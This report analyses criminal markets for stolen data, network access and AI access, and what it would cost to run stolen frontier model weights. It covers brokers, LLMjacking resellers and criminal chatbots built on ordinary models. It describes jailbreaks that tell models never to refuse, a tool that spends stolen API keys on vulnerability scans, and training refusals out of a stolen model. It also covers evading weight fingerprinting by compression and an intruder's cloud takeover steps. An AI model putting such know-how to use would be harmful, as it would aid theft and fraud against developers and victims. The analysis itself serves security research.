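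The median ransom Coveware recorded in the second quarter of 2026, across all kinds of attack, was $150,000. The average was $1.88 million, because a few victims, notably law firms with sensitive client records, paid very large amounts. If a thief has a 15 per cent chance of being paid, the expected return is $22,500 at the median and about $282,000 at the average. These estimates are rough, since the payments are not limited to cases of pure data theft. They suggest that a thief with ordinary files might reasonably settle for the tens of thousands of dollars TeamPCP was asking, while a thief with a law firm's secrets would do better to extort the firm than to sell the data.

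Victims who refuse to pay have good reasons. When police took down the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, they found it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 another group stole customers' sales records from Klue, a software supplier. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a second criminal group had samples and the names of the victims. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* quotes Coveware's view that paying to suppress stolen data has "de minimis to zero utility".

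### How often an auction finds a buyer

Rapid7 gives surprisingly high sales figures for two gangs that auction stolen data. WarLock reported selling data from about 55 per cent of the victims it had claimed by November 2025. For Rhysida, which had claimed 224 attacks, the share was about 67 per cent, including cases in which it sold only some of the files. Rhysida's auctions usually last a week, and five running in October 2025 had starting prices of 5 to 10 bitcoin, then roughly $550,000 to $1.1 million.

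These rates rely on the gangs' own announcements. A gang can mark data "sold" without selling it, and doing so may frighten the next victim. The label can also hide a ransom the owner paid quietly or an auction that drew no bids. Rapid7 itself notes that gangs often reserve auctions for prominent victims, which is hard to reconcile with Rhysida finding buyers for data from about 150 organisations. Some of the sales are probably real, but the percentages are better treated as an upper limit on actual sales.

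The outcomes that outsiders can verify are mostly free releases, partly because private sales leave no public evidence. In April 2026, for example, the security company Checkmarx confirmed that Lapsus$ had published 96 gigabytes of data from the company's private code repository, according to Security Boulevard's *Checkmarx Confirms LAPSUS$ Hackers Leaked Its Stolen GitHub Data* (2026).

Older cases are similar. In February 2021 thieves auctioned code from CD Projekt Red, the Polish maker of the game *Cyberpunk 2077*, starting at $1 million, or $7 million for an immediate purchase. They closed the auction and claimed to have accepted an outside offer, but no buyer was ever identified, and stolen files were circulating online within months. Later that year, thieves who took code from the games company Electronic Arts reportedly hoped for $28 million. They found no buyer, failed to get money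 from the company and released the files.

When Lapsus$ stole data from the chip company Nvidia in 2022, it made demands of Nvidia instead of relying on outside buyers. According to Lenta.ru, it first demanded money, then wanted Nvidia to remove the limits on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards, which no outside buyer could have done.

### Why stolen code is cheap, and whether weights would be

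Honest companies will not buy stolen code, although the victim's competitors would otherwise be the natural customers. A company that built stolen code into a product could face a lawsuit over the whole product, and any employee who knew where the code came from could report it. The remaining potential buyers are companies willing to take that risk, and criminals or governments looking for ways to attack the victim. Kannegieter expects Chinese AI developers to seek out data like Mercor's, and cites Anthropic's accusations that several of them distilled Claude on a large scale. His argument shows a motive, but the only evidence of an actual purchase is Lapsus$'s farewell message.

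Legal risk would also keep most established AI companies from buying stolen weights. That risk matters less to the market as a whole, because a model is useful to people who don't want to compete with its developer. A fraud gang has no use for GitHub's billing system, but it could use a capable model to write messages to its victims, and it has no product that a court could ban.

Stolen code is also hard to use on its own. GitHub's software depends on the company's servers, databases and internal services, and on staff who know why the code is written as it is. Someone who bought all 3,800 repositories could study them, but would still be far from able to run a second GitHub. An attacker could immediately use only any passwords and access keys left in the files, and GitHub started replacing the most important ones within about a day of finding the breach.

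A buyer could still search the code for flaws, which takes skill and time. Daily Security Review suggests that the internal code of CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding security flaws, would reveal what the tool misses. The code would probably give a buyer less of an advantage than that implies, because GitHub already publishes the queries CodeQL runs.

Weights differ most from source code in that they are useful without the developer's staff or systems, and the developer cannot disable a copy by changing a password. Stolen weights should therefore be worth considerably more than most of the same company's code to a buyer who can run them. The exception is the code for running the model, which would save the buyer some of the work of adapting free software. TeamPCP claimed to have code of this kind from Mistral. A thief with both the weights and the matching code could charge more for the two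 together.

Buyers can't be sure that a sale is exclusive, which lowers the price further. A competitor who buys trade secrets wants an advantage over everyone else, and loses it if the seller finds a second customer. TeamPCP offered to "shred the data on our end", but no buyer could check that it had. LockBit's victims had paid for the same kind of promise. A seller of model weights couldn't offer a better guarantee, but a buyer who only wants a working model doesn't need one, as long as he has no reason to expect a free copy soon. The usual threat to release the data for free would therefore be a mistake with such a buyer, because it would give him a reason to wait.

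Mercor's data is the closest of the three to weights, because another AI company could train on it without Mercor's systems. It also had the highest asking price, which fits the idea that buyers pay more for goods they can use on their own. But the price is weak evidence for this, because the same four terabytes included passport scans and other personal records, which fraudsters buy, and nobody outside the sale knows which part of the data the $1 million was meant to cover.

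## What access to company networks and AI models sells for

A thief has to get into a company's network before copying anything from it, and access brokers make a living from that step alone. They confirm that the way in works and usually sell it to someone who works with a ransomware gang. According to *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026), a brief by the security firm ZeroFox, buying access saves weeks of preparation, and the buyer can start locking the victim's files within hours.

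### How brokers describe and price access

Brokers rarely name the victim, because a company that recognises itself can shut them out before anyone pays. According to Cyberint's *Initial Access Brokers Report* (2025), which draws on listings from four criminal forums, they instead disclose the victim's country, industry and annual revenue, the type of access and its privileges, the number of machines on the network and often the antivirus software. One broker asked $1,200 for a remote connection, with ordinary user privileges, to an American corporation. Brokers with an established reputation sometimes announce only that they have access to sell and wait for buyers to contact them.

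The victim's revenue affects the price of network access most, because it suggests how large a ransom the victim could pay. Brokers usually copy the revenue figure from business directories, so it can be wrong. ZeroFox found that brokers also charge more for access to organizations in North America, Western Europe and Australia, for access to organizations in sectors such as finance and health care, and for access that the victim is unlikely to discover soon. An ordinary user's login typically costs $500 to $5,000, while an administrator's login for the whole network averages about $8,200.

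Researchers have published several sets of asking prices. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) covers the second half of 2025. Rapid7's previous study covered the second half of 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*.

| Study | Sample | Asking prices |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberint | Four forums, 2023 | Median $1,000, average $1,979; 4% at $10,000 or more |
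| Cyberint | Four forums, 2024 | Average $2,047; 58% under $1,000; 7% at $10,000 or more |
| Rapid7's earlier study | Three forums, July to December 2024 | Average just over $2,700; 39% between $500 and $1,000 |
| Rapid7 | Five forums, 530 threads, July to December 2025 | Average $113,275; almost $6,400 on the forum RAMP |
| ZeroFox | Its own monitoring, to early 2026 | Cheaper tier under $500 on average; large companies $50,000 to over $100,000 |

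The $113,275 average is a poor guide to what a typical buyer pays. Rapid7 had added two forums to its sample, and one of them, DarkForums, had by far the highest asking prices. If every thread gave a price, the average on DarkForums must have been around $260,000. Sellers asked for much less on RAMP, which admits members by invitation, than on DarkForums, which is fairly easy to join. Two sellers posted 79 per cent of the threads on RAMP, so its prices mostly reflect what those two asked. Among the older forums, average prices rose sixfold on Exploit but halved on BreachForums.

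ZeroFox's average for the cheaper tier was about $1,400 in early 2023. Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention company, found that the average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026 and blamed oversupply, according to The Record. The usual price is therefore probably under $1,000, with a few offers far above it.

Payments are better evidence than advertisements. The Record also reported that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, had counted about $14 million paid to access brokers, the same as in previous years. That is less than the $20 million Operation Zero advertised for a single phone exploit chain. Chainalysis can count only payments to accounts it has linked to brokers, so the real total is higher, but the trade looks small compared with the damage it makes possible. One broker, known as Miyako, charged an average of $562.50. After one of his break-ins,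 a ransomware gang he was linked to at the time demanded $150,000 from the victim.

Listings often stay up for days or weeks before someone buys. ZeroFox counted about 370 listings in the first quarter of 2026, down from 620 a year earlier. It attributes the fall mainly to police closing forums and brokers moving to private channels, particularly for the most valuable access. Researchers who monitor forums are therefore more likely to see cheaper offers than an offer involving a frontier AI company, which would be expensive.

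### Access to an AI developer

A broker could sell access to an AI developer's network before anyone had taken any weights. The buyer would then have to find the files and move terabytes past the security staff. Cyberint counts state-sponsored hackers among brokers' customers, and a state that wanted a particular model might find buying access a cheap way to start.

The usual listing, which gives a company's revenue, country and industry, would work badly for selling access to a leading AI developer. Few companies have as much revenue, so these details would probably identify the developer to anyone who read the forum, including its own security staff. Revenue would also be a poor basis for the price. A ransomware gang wants to know how much the company could pay, but a buyer who wanted the weights would care whether the login reached the servers that held them, and an ordinary employee's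 login probably would not.

The closest documented listing dates from August 2024. Sam Bent's *[Access For Sale] AI Company for 15k*, a blog post, describes a forum member who asked $15,000, negotiable, for access to an AI company's accounts, including its Shopify online shop, Cloudflare and Microsoft logins, payment services and a private programming interface. The price is high for the trade, but most of the accounts seem to belong to the website and shop of a small business, and the list does not mention model files or training servers. The blog post is the only source for the listing, and no sale is on record.

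In February 2025 a forum user claimed to be selling 20 million OpenAI logins, according to Firstpost's *Hacker claims he stole over 20 million credentials from OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of a breach. Even if the logins were genuine, they belonged to customers. A buyer could have used them to run ChatGPT or read people's conversations, but not to enter OpenAI's network.

ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that the security firm Wiz examined 50 AI companies and found that 65 per cent had exposed working keys, passwords or similar secrets on GitHub. One company's leaked access codes for Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models, opened about a thousand private models. Whoever found the codes first could presumably have downloaded weights without paying a broker. ITPro does not name the company, and there is no sign that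 any of the models was at the frontier.

### Discounted use of frontier models

The closest thing to a market in stolen frontier AI is the sale of unauthorized access to models, which leaves the weights on the developer's servers. Security firms call the underlying crime LLMjacking, which means using someone else's AI account, API key or server without permission, or selling that use. An API key is a code that lets a program send requests to a model at the key owner's expense.

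People are searching for unprotected AI servers on a large scale. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like one, and it received more than 127,000 requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most were attempts to find usable models, use stolen keys or locate exposed settings files. Many were probably automated, so the count is a poor measure of how many criminals were involved.

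Google's threat intelligence researchers found underground sellers offering models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site. Official subscriptions to the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude cost up to $200 a month, which the largest discount would reduce to $6. Some sellers promise "guaranteed access" and replace an account for free if the provider blocks it. LB.ua doesn't give the typical discount or the number of sales, and it isn't possible to tell from advertisements how long a discounted account lasts.

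Research by Okta, a company that sells login security, explains how sellers can charge so little. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports discounts of 70 to 90 per cent and traces the supply to two sources. One is theft from customers, in which malicious software copies API keys and session tokens (the small files that keep a user logged in) from infected computers. Okta examined data from 5,871 infected machines, released on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026, and found thousands of session tokens that still worked for technology and AI companies, along with dozens of working API keys.

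Victims can lose far more than the thieves earn. One software architect was billed $25,000, and an organisation was charged nearly $1 million before it stopped the fraud. A reseller offering a 90 per cent discount would have collected $2,500 for the usage billed to the architect.

The other source is the free credit that cloud companies and AI developers give new customers, which fraudsters collect by opening accounts in bulk. One service built this way, Poison Claude, charges 5 to 15 per cent of Anthropic's official price, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). Customers pay in cryptocurrency, receive a key, and set their software to send its requests to Poison Claude. The service passes each request to the real Claude through one of its pooled accounts and returns the answer.

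A configuration error let Okta's researchers see that Poison Claude had 881 users, 872 of them active. This is unusually good evidence for this market, where most user numbers come from advertisements, but it doesn't show how much each customer spent. The researchers estimated that a similar service, Ecomagent, had nearly 970 users. Many customers of such services may just want cheaper tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies charge) or live in China, where they can't use the American models directly. Their purchases are still relevant to the price of stolen weights because they show what people will pay for a frontier model when they don't much care how the seller got it.

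The trade may be older than these services. TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web* reports that the security firm eSentire had earlier counted more than 400 stolen AI logins sold each day, for about $15 each. More recent evidence suggests that sellers have since become better organised, with support, guarantees and their own websites.

### What Bitsight found on 16 forums

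The security firm Bitsight conducted the broadest survey of this trade, following thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* describes two offers that are directly relevant to the value of model weights.

A reseller called CloseRouter advertised commercial and open-weight models for around ten cents per million tokens. For GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, it charged $0.053 per million input tokens, about 95 per cent less than the developer's price of $1.12. GLM's weights are free, so stealing them cannot explain the low price. CloseRouter must have either cut the cost of running the model, perhaps by using free credits or somebody else's account or hardware, or given customers a weaker model than they had paid for. A seller of stolen frontier weights would not save on running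 the model unless they also stole computing power.

The other offer is a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI, which a seller marketed on a restricted forum. The buyer pastes in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a spending limit and gives the tool a list of targets. The models then look for weaknesses in those targets, and the owners of the keys pay. The tool contains no model of its own, so the seller doesn't need model weights. The seller claimed the tool had found 1,072 weaknesses across 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this.

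Bitsight reports that discussion of AI on the forums rose 45 per cent over the period, while mentions of ransomware fell 49 per cent. These figures are harder to use because they measure discussion rather than purchases. People may have moved their ransomware business to private channels, and a post about AI may be a question, a joke or a complaint. CloseRouter's price list does not show how much anyone bought either.

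### What runs inside the criminal chatbots

Sellers market "dark" chatbots to criminals as AI without restrictions, and often claim to have built the models themselves. Researchers analyzed two of these chatbots and found that they ran on ordinary models.

The Russian security firm Positive Technologies and researchers at ITMO University studied a service called WormGPT using its leaked source code, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* identified the model as Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model of about 14 gigabytes. The service instructed the model to pretend it had no limits, and the model answered questions from public articles about cybersecurity. The advertised tools for scanning networks and writing viruses that change their own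 code did not exist.

About 200 of more than 4,000 registered accounts had paid. This suggests that most people who signed up would not pay, or soon saw that the product was poor. The figures do not measure demand for a genuine frontier model, which none of these customers was offered.

The finding also doesn't cover everything sold as WormGPT. The creator of the original closed it in August 2023, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), and various sellers have used the name since. Some of their versions pass requests to commercial models such as Grok. The reuse of the name probably explains why Help Net Security gives a different number of users, roughly 19,000, for a WormGPT service that suffered a data breach in 2026.

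Kriminal is a newer and better service because it runs on Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, an investigation by the security firm ThreatDown, found that the website's code lists xAI as the main supplier for all chats. Kriminal also offers Claude for long documents and uses a routing service to reach models from Mistral and Meta. When the researchers asked the chatbot what it was, it replied that it was Grok 4. A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, as ThreatDown acknowledges, but the code lists each supplier with a link to the page where the operators top up their credit. These findings contradict Kriminal's advertising, which had described the service as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

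Paid plans cost from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800, so a message costs five to seven cents. The seller claims more than 2,300 active users. Unlike the figure for Poison Claude, that number comes from the seller's homepage.

Other estimates of subscription prices vary widely. Vedomosti quotes an analyst at BI.ZONE, a Russian security firm, who said standard subscriptions cost $20 to $50 a month, premium ones $200 to $350, and the most expensive $1,000 a month or $3,000 a year. In January 2026 another firm, Group-IB, reported at least three sellers who charged $30 to $200 a month and had more than 1,000 users between them. Kommersant reports prices of $60 to $700 for access but doesn't say how long the access lasts. Rapid7 warns that prices change quickly as services close, rebrand or cheat their customers.

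The BI.ZONE analyst says the main customers are beginners, who pay so they don't have to bypass a model's safeguards or run one on their own hardware. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum members asking each other how to set up the AI tools they have bought. People who need that kind of help are unlikely to buy two terabytes of weights that come without software to run them.

### How private weights would compare

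Buyers in this market pay small sums, often less than a legitimate subscription costs, for something that works within minutes, and the seller can keep charging them. A seller with 200 customers paying $50 a month would take in $120,000 a year before costs, about half of what Operation Zero agreed to pay Peter Williams for his first exploit. Unlike Williams, the seller would not have to hand over anything a customer could resell. A thief with frontier weights might therefore prefer to rent out the model rather than sell the file, if he could afford to run it. But he would have to match the prices of sellers who pay little or nothing for computing power.

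Stolen accounts have drawbacks that private weights would avoid. The provider can close an account in the middle of an attack, and may keep records of the requests that help investigators. The model also still has its safeguards. The attackers who sent instructions to Symantec's decoy included a long jailbreak telling the model never to refuse, but a jailbreak that works today may fail after the provider's next update. Anyone running their own copy could remove the refusals once and keep using the modified model.

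How much extra a criminal would pay for this depends on what he is doing. If he writes fraudulent emails, a blocked account is a nuisance, and a seller's guarantee to replace it largely solves the problem. A stolen account also gives him some cover, because the provider's records lead first to the account's real owner. The guarantee is worth much less to a group that has spent weeks preparing an attack, or to a spy who can't let an American company read his requests.

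Only the person who runs the weights gets this privacy, however. Poison Claude's operators can read everything their customers send, and a thief who rented out a stolen model could do the same. The WormGPT breach exposed customers' email addresses and payment details. A criminal who rents a stolen model would escape the developer's monitoring but would have to trust another criminal with his plans. To avoid both the monitoring and the need for trust, he would need his own copy of the weights and the means to run it.

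Another advantage of stolen accounts over stolen weights is that they give access to new models. When Anthropic releases a better Claude, a reseller of stolen accounts can offer it almost at once, while someone who stole the weights still has the old model. Stolen weights would have the clearest advantage if the developer had not released the model, since no customer account would give access to it.

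## What a buyer would need to run stolen weights

A buyer with a copy of a frontier model doesn't need the developer's servers, but does need other servers that are large enough to run it. The main constraint is memory. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read the weights again for each token. They can do this quickly only if all the weights are in the fast memory attached to the chips.

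The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, so an open-weight model has to stand in for them. Mistral Large 4 is convenient because its specifications are public, although Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* ranks its preview version behind at least five Chinese open models. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) puts it at about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which about 52 billion are active for each token. Most of the model consists of 128 parts called experts, and each token uses four of them plus one that is always active, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. This design cuts the computation to about a twentieth of what the model would need if it used every parameter for each token. It doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts.

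### From the size of the file to the number of chips

Mistral Large 4 takes up about 1,050 gigabytes at 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter. Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, according to Spheron, a company that rents out such chips. The standard server contains eight of them, or 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves about 78 gigabytes once the weights are loaded.

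That is too little, because the server also has to store intermediate results for every token of every conversation in progress. The free serving program vLLM has a guide to running a much smaller model, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*. That model's weights take up about 134 gigabytes and fit on a single B200, the H200's successor, but the guide warns that this leaves little room for long conversations. It recommends eight H200s, which together have about eight times as much memory as the weights need.

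Operators also leave some memory free to avoid crashes. The launch command in *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the hosting company Vultr's instructions for an earlier Mistral model, limits the program to 90 per cent of the memory. On eight H200s that is 1,015 gigabytes, which is too little to load the 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4. The operator would need a second server, or a single server with eight B200s, which Vultr lists as having 1.43 terabytes of memory.

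The rents below assume $4 per chip-hour, which is a round number and not a quoted price. Real rents depend on the chip, the length of the contract and how scarce chips are. An eight-chip server running all month (730 hours) uses 5,840 chip-hours, so each dollar more or less per chip-hour changes its monthly rent by $5,840. The table's server counts assume that 90 per cent of each H200 server's memory is usable.

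| Model | Weights at 8 bits | Servers and monthly rent | Weights at 4 bits | Servers and monthly rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, 675 billion parameters | 675 GB | 1, about $23,000 | 338 GB | 1, about $23,000 |
| Mistral Large 4, 1.05 trillion | 1,050 GB | 2, about $47,000 | 525 GB | 1, about $23,000 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 3, about $70,000 | 1,400 GB | 2, about $47,000 |
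| Assumed closed model, 5 trillion | 5,000 GB | 5, about $117,000 | 2,500 GB | 3, about $70,000 |

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the largest open-weight model in Tom's Hardware's comparison. The 5-trillion figure is hypothetical, and a model that size would barely fit on five servers. The servers would also need fast connections between them to work as a single machine. Each token passes through weights on all five, so unconnected servers in different places would be nearly useless.

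A year's rent for those five servers would be about $1.4 million, slightly more than Peter Williams is known to have received for eight exploits. A government could easily afford that, but most of the criminals in the markets described so far could not, or would have better uses for the money.

### What compression saves and what it costs

An operator can store each weight less precisely, which shrinks the file and reduces the number of chips needed. The 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 is about 610 gigabytes, somewhat more than the 525 that simple division gives, probably because the method leaves part of the model uncompressed. NVIDIA describes a 4-bit recipe for Mistral Large 3 that compresses only the experts. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral specifies four B200s or the newer B300s for the 4-bit file. At the assumed price, half a server costs about $11,700 a month.

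The loss of quality at 4 bits seems modest for short texts. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, the developer's notes to the 4-bit version of the previous model, reports a drop in performance on inputs longer than about 64,000 tokens and a minor one on images. A fraudster writing emails would not notice, but someone using the model to search a large program for flaws might, because that work involves reading a lot of code at once.

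Compression also makes the model harder to modify. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* recommends the 8-bit version for further training because it can be more precise. A buyer who wanted to train away the refusals would therefore do better to start from the larger file, rent extra hardware, and compress the result afterwards. Older chips can also hold a 4-bit model, but they run it no faster than an 8-bit one, according to vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*.

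Volunteers have compressed Mistral Large 4 much further. Spider's Web reports a version of 298 gigabytes, and Lautier reports one of 233 gigabytes that stores most of the model at about one bit per parameter. Lautier adds that no one has published measurements of how much quality these versions lose. Their smaller size makes it possible to run the model outside a data centre. Staff at Hugging Face ran Mistral Large 4 at about 15 tokens a second on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. They must have used one of the smaller versions, since the 4-bit file would not have fitted.

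A thief could not openly ask volunteers to compress a stolen model, so he or his buyer would have to compress it and then work out how much worse it had become.

### What a million tokens would cost

The monthly rent is the same however much the server is used, so the cost of each token depends on how many the server produces. Vultr measured about 75,000 tokens a second on an eight-chip B200 server running four 8-bit copies of a model, and about 124,000 with eight 4-bit copies. Each copy used only one or two chips, so the model was far smaller than Mistral Large 4. These figures are an upper limit for a trillion-parameter model, which would need all eight chips and leave less memory for simultaneous requests.

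The calculation below uses an assumed speed of 7,500 tokens a second for such a model, a tenth of the 8-bit figure. The true speed could be several times higher or lower, depending on the length of the texts and the skill of the operator. The server costs $32 an hour, again at $4 per chip.

| Output of one server | Cost per million tokens at full use | At 10% use |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 tokens a second (measured, smaller model) | $0.12 | $1.19 |
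| 7,500 tokens a second (assumed, trillion-parameter model) | $1.19 | $11.85 |

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* gives the official price as $2.10 per million tokens of output. Input costs $0.70 per million tokens, or a tenth of that for text the service has recently processed. If only output is counted, a private server has to be busy about 56 per cent of the time to match Mistral's price. Counting input would favour the private copy somewhat, particularly for work that involves reading long documents. So would comparing it with a leading closed model, because developers generally charge more for those.

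Mistral and other developers keep their servers busy by pooling customers. They also save money by processing requests together, since chips can read a set of weights from memory once and apply it to hundreds of requests. Vultr's settings for Mistral Large 3 allow up to 1,024 simultaneous requests. A single user gets almost none of this benefit and still needs the whole model in memory.

A fraud gang that sends 1,000 individually written messages a day, each 500 tokens long, needs about 15 million tokens a month. Mistral would charge about $32 for these, plus a little for input. A rented server would cost over $23,000 a month, or about $1,560 per million tokens. Even at 100,000 messages a day, Mistral would charge only about $3,150 a month. The gang also has still cheaper options, since criminals resell access to better models at a large discount.

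A gang could reduce the cost by saving up its work and running it all in one short rental. At 7,500 tokens a second, a server would generate a month's 15 million tokens in about 33 minutes. Spheron says downloading Mistral Large 3 to a server takes one to two hours, so an afternoon's rental, at about $130, would probably be enough for the larger model. Saving up work isn't possible for an attack in which the model has to react to what it finds, or for a chatbot that victims can write to at any hour. The gang would then have to rent the server for the whole operation, at about $5,400 a week.

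A buyer could also sell an idle server's spare capacity, but every customer could then examine the model, including the developer's staff posing as customers. Banerjee points out that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a suspicious service. It is not publicly known whether any developer does this.

### Software, staff and a host

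Mistral publishes instructions for running its models, and users still run into trouble. In *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, Mistral AI said it had not had time to add the model to Transformers, a standard software library, before release. When Mistral published Medium 3.5, the stable version of vLLM, another common library, could not run it, and users had to install a test version. These delays were short because Mistral and many outside programmers worked on the fixes and could see the models' designs. With a stolen model, only the people who had it would do this work.

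Setup mistakes can also go unnoticed. Prem AI's *How to Self-Host Mistral Large 3* warns that leaving out three settings makes the software split text into tokens differently from how the model learned. The model still produces readable text, but of lower quality, particularly when it has to operate other programs. The buyer of a stolen model could compare his results with the official service if the developer had released the model. Otherwise, he might never learn that his copy was performing badly.

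The buyer needs at least one engineer who has run large models across many chips, and more than one if the model's design is unusual. Engineers with that experience can earn a lot legally, so a gang would have to pay well or find someone with other reasons to help. A state could assign the work to its own technicians. A thief who had worked for the developer might be the best candidate, but investigators would probably be looking for them.

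The buyer also needs servers to run the model. Criminals often rent from "bulletproof" hosts, companies that ignore complaints and police requests, but these mainly offer ordinary servers. Eight-chip AI servers cost several hundred thousand dollars each, so buying them for customers who might disappear would be a considerable risk for a host.

An ordinary AI hosting company may be easier to use. The buyer could register as a small business under a false name and pay on time. The company would see him running a very large model, but many honest customers run large open-weight models. Developers could give hosts digital fingerprints to help them find stolen weight files, but the files would no longer match if the buyer compressed the weights or trained them further. His payments or his use of the model would be more likely to expose him.

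### Ord's argument about heavy inference

These costs rise if a model needs a lot of computing power for each answer. Developers improve models mainly by using more computing power in training or by letting the model use more during inference, when it works on a problem, for example by writing out long chains of reasoning. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that a shift from training to inference would make model weights less worth stealing.

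Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, considers what would happen if training stayed at about the level of GPT-4 while developers spent 100 times more on inference. Stealing the weights would save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year as methods and chips improved. The thief would still have to pay for all the inference. If he used the model on anything like the scale of the leading ones, inference would make up most of his costs and far exceed what the developer had spent on training.

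Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of spending, in which each order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of extra inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training:

*effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference*

A hundredfold increase in inference is two orders of magnitude, which counts as 1.4 orders of magnitude of training, or about 25 times more. A thief who stole the weights but could not afford the extra inference would have a model that performed as if it had a twenty-fifth of the training. Ord warns against relying too heavily on such formulas. Extra inference helps most with long tasks and tasks where the model can check its answer, such as mathematics and programming, and existing techniques stop helping after a certain point.

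The argument depends on where developers spend the additional computing power. Ord also considers the possibility that they use heavy inference during training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, learned this way. It played thousands of games using a slow search through possible moves, then trained to predict the result of the search without doing it. Repeating this made it much better at choosing moves without searching. If a language model is trained like that, the developer has already done much of the computation, and the thief gets the benefit along with the weights. Ord expects developers to do some of both.

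Further training may still improve a model's weights considerably. Mistral trained the preview version of Mistral Large 4 for three more weeks before releasing it, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands, rose from 28 to 41 per cent. Mistral also says the model uses on average 47 per cent fewer tokens per task than a competing model.

The amount of inference also differs greatly between models of similar ability. In Tom's Hardware's comparison, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on the general index at $0.13 per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 45 at $2.01. Prices don't directly measure computing power, but a fifteenfold gap suggests that the two models use very different amounts of it. Ord's argument would apply much more strongly to a stolen model that resembled GLM-5.3 than to one that resembled MiMo.

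### How much computing power a criminal needs

Even when inference is heavy, Ord's conclusion applies to thieves who want to run a model on a large scale, and most criminal buyers would not. Suppose an answer normally takes 1,000 tokens and the hundredfold increase raises this to 100,000. The rented server in the earlier example could still produce about 6,500 such answers a day, for $768. A public service that gave 100 million answers a day would need more than 15,000 of these servers, at about $12 million a day, so Ord's argument is decisive for a company that wants to compete with OpenAI. It barely matters for a gang or an intelligence unit with a few hundred difficult problems a day, which would need only one server.

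The gang has to rent a whole server to run a private copy, so heavy inference, such as longer reasoning, uses capacity that would otherwise sit idle. This holds until the gang needs a second server.

A desktop is fast enough for the work criminals can already do with free models, but too slow for much of the work that would justify buying a frontier model. At 15 tokens a second, the Apple computer would write about 1.3 million tokens a day, or roughly 2,600 of the fraud gang's messages. But an answer that needed 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take almost two hours, and an attack that used ten million tokens would take more than a week.

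Most criminals need little model output, but resellers are the main exception. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a supplier to one resale service who made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. A group serving that much demand from stolen weights would face the costs Ord describes.

Improvements in free models partly offset the benefit of cheaper hardware to someone holding stolen weights. The 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4 needs two servers with H200 chips but only one with B200s, and later chips will presumably do the same for larger models. But GLM-5.3-Flash, a free model with 320 billion parameters, is less than a third the size of Mistral Large 4 and scored 42 on the general index, against 38 for Mistral's preview version. By the time a criminal can comfortably afford to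 run the stolen model, he may be able to download a smaller one that is just as good.

### Running a model on a victim's servers

Some criminals avoid renting computers by using a victim's. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that criminal and state-linked groups were breaking into companies' cloud servers and installing their own AI models, according to LB.ua. One case involved a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. LB.ua didn't report which models the groups installed or how large they were. Nothing indicates that any were stolen, and a group could install an open-weight model in the same way.

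ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes a case that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated. The intruder found a GitHub access token that a developer had accidentally exposed and used it to enter the victim's Google Cloud account. There, the intruder turned on Google's Gemini service, started powerful computers, installed two AI programs, LiteLLM and Manus, and made both programs reachable from the internet. They also created an account with editing rights so they could return, and searched the victim's database for more keys. Finally, they requested a higher limit on Nvidia RTX 6000 chips and kept several large machines running at the victim's expense.

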